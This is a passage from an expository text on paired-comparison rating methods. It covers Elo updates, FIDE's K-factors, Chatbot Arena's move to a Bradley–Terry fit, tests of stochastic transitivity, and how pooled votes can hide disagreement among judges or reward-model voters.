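A gradient step moves a parameter uphill by a fixed multiple of the slope. With step size $\eta$, A's log-strength changes by $\eta(S-p)$, and A's rating by $173.7\,\eta(S-p)$. This is Elo's update with $K = 173.7\,\eta$, so a K-factor of 20 corresponds to a step size of 0.115 in log-strength. At fixed strengths, the sum of $S - p$ over all of A's games is A's observed wins minus expected wins, which maximum likelihood sets to zero. Elo's method takes one small gradient step after each game.

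Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The weaker player's expected score was $1/(1+10^{0.5})$, or 0.24, so with $K = 20$ the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or 15.2 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. The gap shrinks from 200 points to about 170, and the weaker player's expected score in a rematch rises to 0.27. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only 4.8 points.

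FIDE's own procedure differs in several details. The rules that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 add up each player's surprises over a month and then multiply by K. The K-factor is:

- 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, and for players up to the end of the year they turn 18, as long as they are rated under 2300
- 20 for other players who have never reached 2400
- 10 for everyone who has reached 2400, even if their rating later falls

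FIDE also treats a gap of more than 400 points as 400 unless the player is rated 2650 or above. It takes expected scores from a printed table, whose entries follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 286 points. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older handbook page, calls the logistic formula a close approximation to the table. An expected score of 95% corresponds to a gap of 470 points in the table and 512 under the logistic formula. Official chess ratings are therefore closer to Thurstone's Case V than to Bradley–Terry, and the gradient argument holds for them only approximately.

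FIDE calculates a player's first rating by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which is much like using Newman's prior. A newcomer who wins all five games against real opponents rated 1800 then has 6 points out of 7, which the table converts to a rating of 2109. Newman's method gives the same record a strength of 6, which corresponds to a rating of 2111.

### What a constant K costs and buys

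Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start with equal ratings, A wins ten games in a row, and then B wins the next ten. Maximum likelihood estimates that they are equally strong. With $K = 20$, Elo updates leave A 68 points behind, and reversing the order would leave A 68 points ahead. The Elo result is more useful if A got worse halfway through, but if nothing changed, the 68-point gap is an error.

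The ratings also never settle. Even when every player's strength is constant, each new result pushes two ratings up or down by a multiple of K. A rough calculation shows the trade-off for a player whose strength is constant and who meets equally strong, correctly rated opponents:

| K-factor | Games to halve an initial error | Typical fluctuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 29 points |
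| 20 | 24 | 42 points |
| 40 | 12 | 59 points |

Raising K from 10 to 40 makes a rating adapt four times as fast and fluctuate twice as much. FIDE's choices make sense given this tradeoff, because juniors improve quickly, newcomers start from poor estimates, and an established master's strength changes slowly.

Mathematicians have only recently worked out what the ratings converge to. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) assumes that results follow the Bradley–Terry model with constant strengths and that a fixed random rule chooses who plays whom. It also caps the ratings, unlike most real systems. An individual rating keeps fluctuating, but its average over a long period is close to the true value with high probability. The paper's bound on the squared error has one part that shrinks as games accumulate and another, proportional to the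 step size K, that doesn't, so removing all the error requires a smaller K as well as more games.

Their error bound matches the best known bounds for maximum likelihood up to logarithmic factors, even though the rule uses each game only once. This requires a step size suited to the number of games and pairings that connect the field well. The bound shows how the error scales but is little guide to its size in practice, because it contains the factor $e^{4M}$, where $M$ is the largest allowed distance of a log-strength from the average. If players range up to 347 points either side of the average, $M$ is 2 and the factor is almost 3,000.

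Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, drop the cap but assume that every pair is equally likely to meet. They prove that the distribution of the ratings approaches its long-run form exponentially fast, and that for small K the average error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{K}$, in line with the table above. They also show that the ratings are biased. The expected scores are right on average, but because the curve flattens towards 100%, a fluctuating rating gap has to be too wide on average to produce them. In their simulations of two players, with a deliberately large K, the average ratings exaggerated the difference in skill. The effect is small at the K-factors used in chess.

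Chess breaks the assumptions of both papers, since players improve and decline and organisers tend to pair people of similar ability. But Elo updates were meant for changing strengths. Maximum likelihood gives a game from ten years ago the same weight as yesterday's unless the analyst discards or discounts it. It also needs the full record of results, whereas an Elo system needs to store only the current ratings. Players can check an Elo rating change with a pocket calculator.

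### Chatbot Arena's change of method

Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023 with Elo updates and replaced them with a Bradley–Terry fit that December. LMSYS switched because the Elo ratings varied considerably and it was hard to find a K-factor that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). In *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, bryanyzhu (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Before the switch, LMSYS had worked around this by recalculating the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes.

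Neither of Elo's advantages mattered much here. LMSYS had the complete record of votes, so it didn't need a method that works without one, and most of the models were fixed software whose performance would not change. The switch hardly altered the ranking, and the average ratings under the two methods were very similar. The confidence intervals improved, because they had been too wide and now reflected how many votes each model had.

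LMSYS still assumed that each model's strength was constant, but companies can change a model they host without notice. It therefore began to list dated versions separately. The March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it had previously combined, were rated 1201 and 1152. That gap implies users would prefer the older version about 57% of the time, though LMSYS warned that a change in the site's users or the lack of common opponents might explain the difference.

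A University of Michigan study found that rankings from Elo updates depended heavily on the settings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) also reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had an equal number of comparisons. This is too strong as a general claim, because the likelihood equations allow for unequal numbers of comparisons, as in Dykstra's test. But a new model with few votes can easily rank too high by luck, and a ranking alone doesn't show that.

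The site, now called Arena, still ranked models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes in 2026, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the fit has given less weight to votes from frequent match-ups, so that older models with many votes don't dominate. This widens the confidence intervals. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the reweighting would only waste information, so it makes sense only if the model is an approximation.

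In May 2026 Arena added two terms to the fit, after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, an order effect of the kind that Bradley's constant for going first describes. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

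## Tests of transitivity and of a single strength

Arena's extra terms correct for position and company, but the fit still gives each language model one strength. This can go wrong in three ways. Results can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. An item can have several abilities that matter against different opponents, so one number describes it badly even if the items have a clear order. Judges can also differ, so that the strengths describe an average taste that no individual has.

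### How much the formula demands

Researchers describe the regularity of paired results with conditions called stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the two earlier figures. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, argue for a moderate version, which uses the smaller figure instead. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the conditions compare as follows:

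| Condition | A's chance of beating C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% |
| Bradley–Terry | 81.8% |

Bradley–Terry is therefore stricter than strong transitivity, which would also allow 95%. Thurstone's Case V gives 82.3% here and also satisfies strong transitivity, as does any model that passes the difference between two strengths through a rising curve. So a violation of strong transitivity is evidence against a single strength, whatever the shape of the curve.

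Rock-paper-scissors violates even the weak condition. If every pair meets equally often, rock, paper and scissors each win half their games. Maximum likelihood therefore gives them equal strengths, and the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, although every result is certain. The win totals are the same as for three evenly matched players, so the cycle is visible only in the record of who beat whom.

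### The test of fit and the tasting panels

The test of fit uses that record to compare the best-fitting strengths with a freer model that gives every pair its own win probability. The freer model matches the observed shares exactly, so it always makes the results at least as probable as Bradley–Terry does. The statistic is again twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If Bradley–Terry is right and each pair has met often enough, the statistic should average the number of extra parameters in the freer model, called the test's degrees of freedom.

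Dykstra's taste test compared five pairs, and the model has three free strengths, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The statistic is 2.02, well below the 5% critical value of 5.99, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model.

The data are also consistent with a fairly large departure from the product rule, though. Tasters preferred Version 2 to Version 3 by 46 to 17, and Version 3 to Version 1 by 39 to 15. Multiplying these odds gives Version 2 an advantage of 7.0 to 1 over Version 1, but in direct comparisons it won by 112 to 28, or 4 to 1. The indirect figure is 1.8 times the direct one, where the product rule predicts a ratio of 1, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 4.4.

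Bradley's wider experience is probably better evidence than this one pass. He reported that the model usually fitted the data he had seen from food technology and consumer testing. When it didn't, at least one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever that item came up. This is the problem of several abilities, and it suggests that the model works best on variations of one product. However, Bradley's report is a practitioner's impression, without a count of successes and failures.

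A good fit to pooled results can also hide disagreement between judges. In a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times.

| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, wins out of 10 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge 2, wins out of 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pooled, wins out of 20 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

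The pooled totals show no evidence that the diets differ, since the test of equal strengths gives 1.08 on two degrees of freedom. A second test, which compares one shared set of strengths with a separate set for each judge, gives 8.50 on two degrees of freedom. If the judges shared the same strengths, a value that large would occur about 1.4% of the time. (Bradley's 1982 table has 8.30, but his other figures give 8.50.) A company that looked only at the pooled totals would conclude that diet made no difference to taste, even though Judge 1 strongly disliked the pork from Diet 1 and Judge 2 chose it most often.

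With only 15 comparisons per judge, this result is more a warning than a finding about pork. Most of the evidence comes from Judge 1. Testing each judge's choices separately against equal strengths gives a statistic of 7.4 for Judge 1 and only 2.2 for Judge 2, which could easily be chance. The analysis was possible because Bradley and Terry recorded which judge made each choice.

### Cycles in choices between gambles

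In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from *a*, which offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, to *e*, which offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step from *a* to *e* raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. They might still choose *e* over *a*, because the difference in chance between those two is obvious.

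Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices tended toward intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's test rejected it at the 5% level for five.

The first participant, a student, chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%. Multiplying the odds along this chain gives a 99.7% chance of choosing *a* over *e*, but the student did so in only 3 of 20 trials. The five gambles won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of their 80 comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives them almost equal strengths. It predicts between 44% and 56% for every pair, as if the student had hardly any preferences. The test-of-fit statistic is roughly 50 on six degrees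 of freedom, and 12.6 would be enough to reject the model.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed that such results show intransitive preferences. One objection was that Tversky had used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a hypothesis made of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne had redone the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution and found only one significant violation among the eight participants.

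Their other objection was that a person's preferences can change from one trial to the next. They describe a professor who always meets a student at whichever place is nearest to that day's classroom. On Mondays the order of the places by distance is A, B, C; on Wednesdays it is B, C, A; and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over a term the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle, although the professor has a consistent ranking every day.

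Mixing rankings can't produce just any cycle, however. The win probabilities must satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

for every three items. The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, while rock-paper-scissors gives 2. Regenwetter and colleagues tested these inequalities on Tversky's data and found a significant violation for one participant out of eight. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened, using the original gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce that many. In simulations with data that broke the inequalities, the test detected the violation 77% of the time, so low power is an unlikely explanation for the result.

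This is a reasonable defence of the participants, but not of the Bradley–Terry model. Tversky's first participant passes the new test easily, with a p-value of 0.34, even though no set of strengths comes close to describing that student's choices. The inequalities hold for any set of strengths, but also for many results that no set of strengths could produce, including the professor's. Predicting choices from one number per gamble will fail whether the cycle comes from intransitive preferences or from changing ones.

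Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that each choice comes from a fresh random draw among a person's possible rankings. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this test with another approach. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task and found that many individual data sets violated weak transitivity in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern, even after they considered transitive explanations.

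Their lotteries draw on a paradox in probability that three-sided dice can illustrate. Suppose die A has faces 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. A rolls higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, each with probability 5/9. A person who always picks the die more likely to roll higher would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time.

All these items were designed to produce cycles, so the experiments are little evidence of how often cycles occur elsewhere. Tversky acknowledged this and noted that several earlier experiments on preference had found no significant violation of weak transitivity. The effect also depends on how far apart the gambles are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning.

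### Similar items

Debreu's bus example showed that similarity distorts choices among three options, but it can also distort choices between two. Carroll and De Soete give the example of someone who is indifferent between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco, but would always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Strong transitivity then requires this person to always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco, which is absurd, since a dollar hardly matters when the holidays are so different. The choices are not cyclic, and they can satisfy moderate transitivity.

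The explanation is that similar items are easy to compare because their shared features cancel out. Thurstone's full law allows for this through the correlation between impressions. If two items are 0.1 apart on the scale, each with a spread of 1, and their impressions fluctuate independently, the better one wins 53% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, it wins 76% of the time. Case V and Bradley–Terry leave out this correlation, so they can fit the two figures only by using a different distance between the items for each.

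In 1971 Rumelhart and Greeno tested whether similarity has this effect on real choices. They asked 234 undergraduates which of two celebrities they would rather interview for 15 minutes, for every pair among three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. Carroll and De Soete report that the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and that Case V fitted them poorly. A model that placed the celebrities on a two-dimensional map fitted better. In this model the student picks the celebrity nearest to an ideal point, which varies from one choice to the next. One dimension separated politicians from entertainers. The other separated film stars from athletes, or possibly women from men, since all the film stars were women and all the athletes were men.

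This is good evidence against one strength per celebrity, but weaker evidence about how any one student chooses. The analysis treated the 234 students' choices as repeated choices by one person. The pooled choices could look much the same if some students simply preferred politicians and others film stars. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeated choices by the same student, which are hard to interpret because people remember which celebrity they picked last time.

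### What millions of games show

Game records contain far more data than any experiment, but most pairs of players never meet, so the ordinary test of fit is useless. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) instead split each set of games in half at random and estimated strengths from one half. They then fitted Bradley–Terry to the other half, with the two players' estimates from the first half as extra predictors. If the model is right, these predictors shouldn't help.

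They did help for chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game Renju. The test statistic was 37 for tennis and 2,020 for chess, and about 7.5 would have been enough to reject the model. This first test did not reject the model for decks in the card game Hearthstone or for Chatbot Arena votes on language models. A second test, which can detect cyclic patterns, rejected it for both.

With 11.6 million chess games, a test can detect even a tiny departure, so a rejection doesn't show that the error is large. Nor does it identify the cause, which may just be that players improve and decline. Tang and colleagues compared how well several rating systems predict the next game, which is a more practical question. Elo and TrueSkill each rate a player with one skill number, though TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain that number is. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent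 cycles. The pairwise method uses only the two players' past results against each other. The scores below are average prediction losses, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Data | Competitors | Games per competitor | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 5,000 | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
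| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Language models | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

In the first six rows, the best system always uses a single skill number, although the model behind it is wrong. Plain Elo loses to Elo2k in Go and, very narrowly, in chess, so this result is partly due to better ways of updating that number.

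Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the loss into the error that would remain with the best possible ratings, chosen in hindsight, and the error from having to learn the ratings from limited results. A richer model reduces the first part and increases the second. The tennis data have only 190,000 matches for about 26 million possible pairs of players, far too few to learn each pair separately. In their experiments, the richer models typically performed poorly below about 2,000 games per player. Elo2k did better for the 27 Hearthstone decks and for a small group of Go players who had each played thousands of games.

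A model can predict the games that take place well and still rank the players incorrectly, because organisers and matching systems decide who meets whom. In most of these data sets, strong players tend to meet strong players. The correlation between opponents' estimated strengths is 0.40 in chess and 0.57 in Scrabble. The schedule would affect only the precision of the estimates if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but when the model is wrong, the estimates themselves depend on the schedule.

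Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players who satisfy strong transitivity, so their true order is clear. Player 2 would win 60% of games against Player 3, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only Player 5 and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 loses 99% of games against Player 1 and wins 70% against Player 4, who beats Player 5 only 51% of the time. From these results, the model gives Player 3 a 98% chance of beating Player 2, but the true chance is 40%. More games on the same schedule would never correct this error. If opponents met at random, the model would, with enough games, correctly rank any players who satisfy strong transitivity, but not necessarily those who satisfy only weak transitivity.

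### Votes on language models

The Arena votes are a useful case because there are so many for each model. Tang and colleagues used 1.5 million votes on 129 models, or about 180 for the average pair. That should be enough for a richer model to show an advantage, but Elo2k hardly improved on a single strength, even when they fitted both in hindsight. Any cycles in the pooled votes must therefore be weak, or of a kind that Elo2k can't represent.

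Pooling votes across different kinds of questions can still hide several abilities, so a model's single strength depends partly on the mix of questions users asked. Suppose a model wins 70% of votes against a rival on programming questions and 40% on all others. If half the questions are about programming, it wins 55% overall and ranks higher than the rival. If only a fifth are, it wins 46% and ranks lower, although neither model has changed.

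Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that it can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. The training data usually combine votes from people who disagree. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The short answer's log-strength is then 0.41 higher, the same as if every voter chose it 60% of the time. A language model trained towards the higher score will learn to give short answers to everyone, including the 40% who never want them. Fitting separate scores for different groups, as Bradley and Terry did for their two pork judges, would reveal the disagreement, but only if the developer knows who cast each vote.
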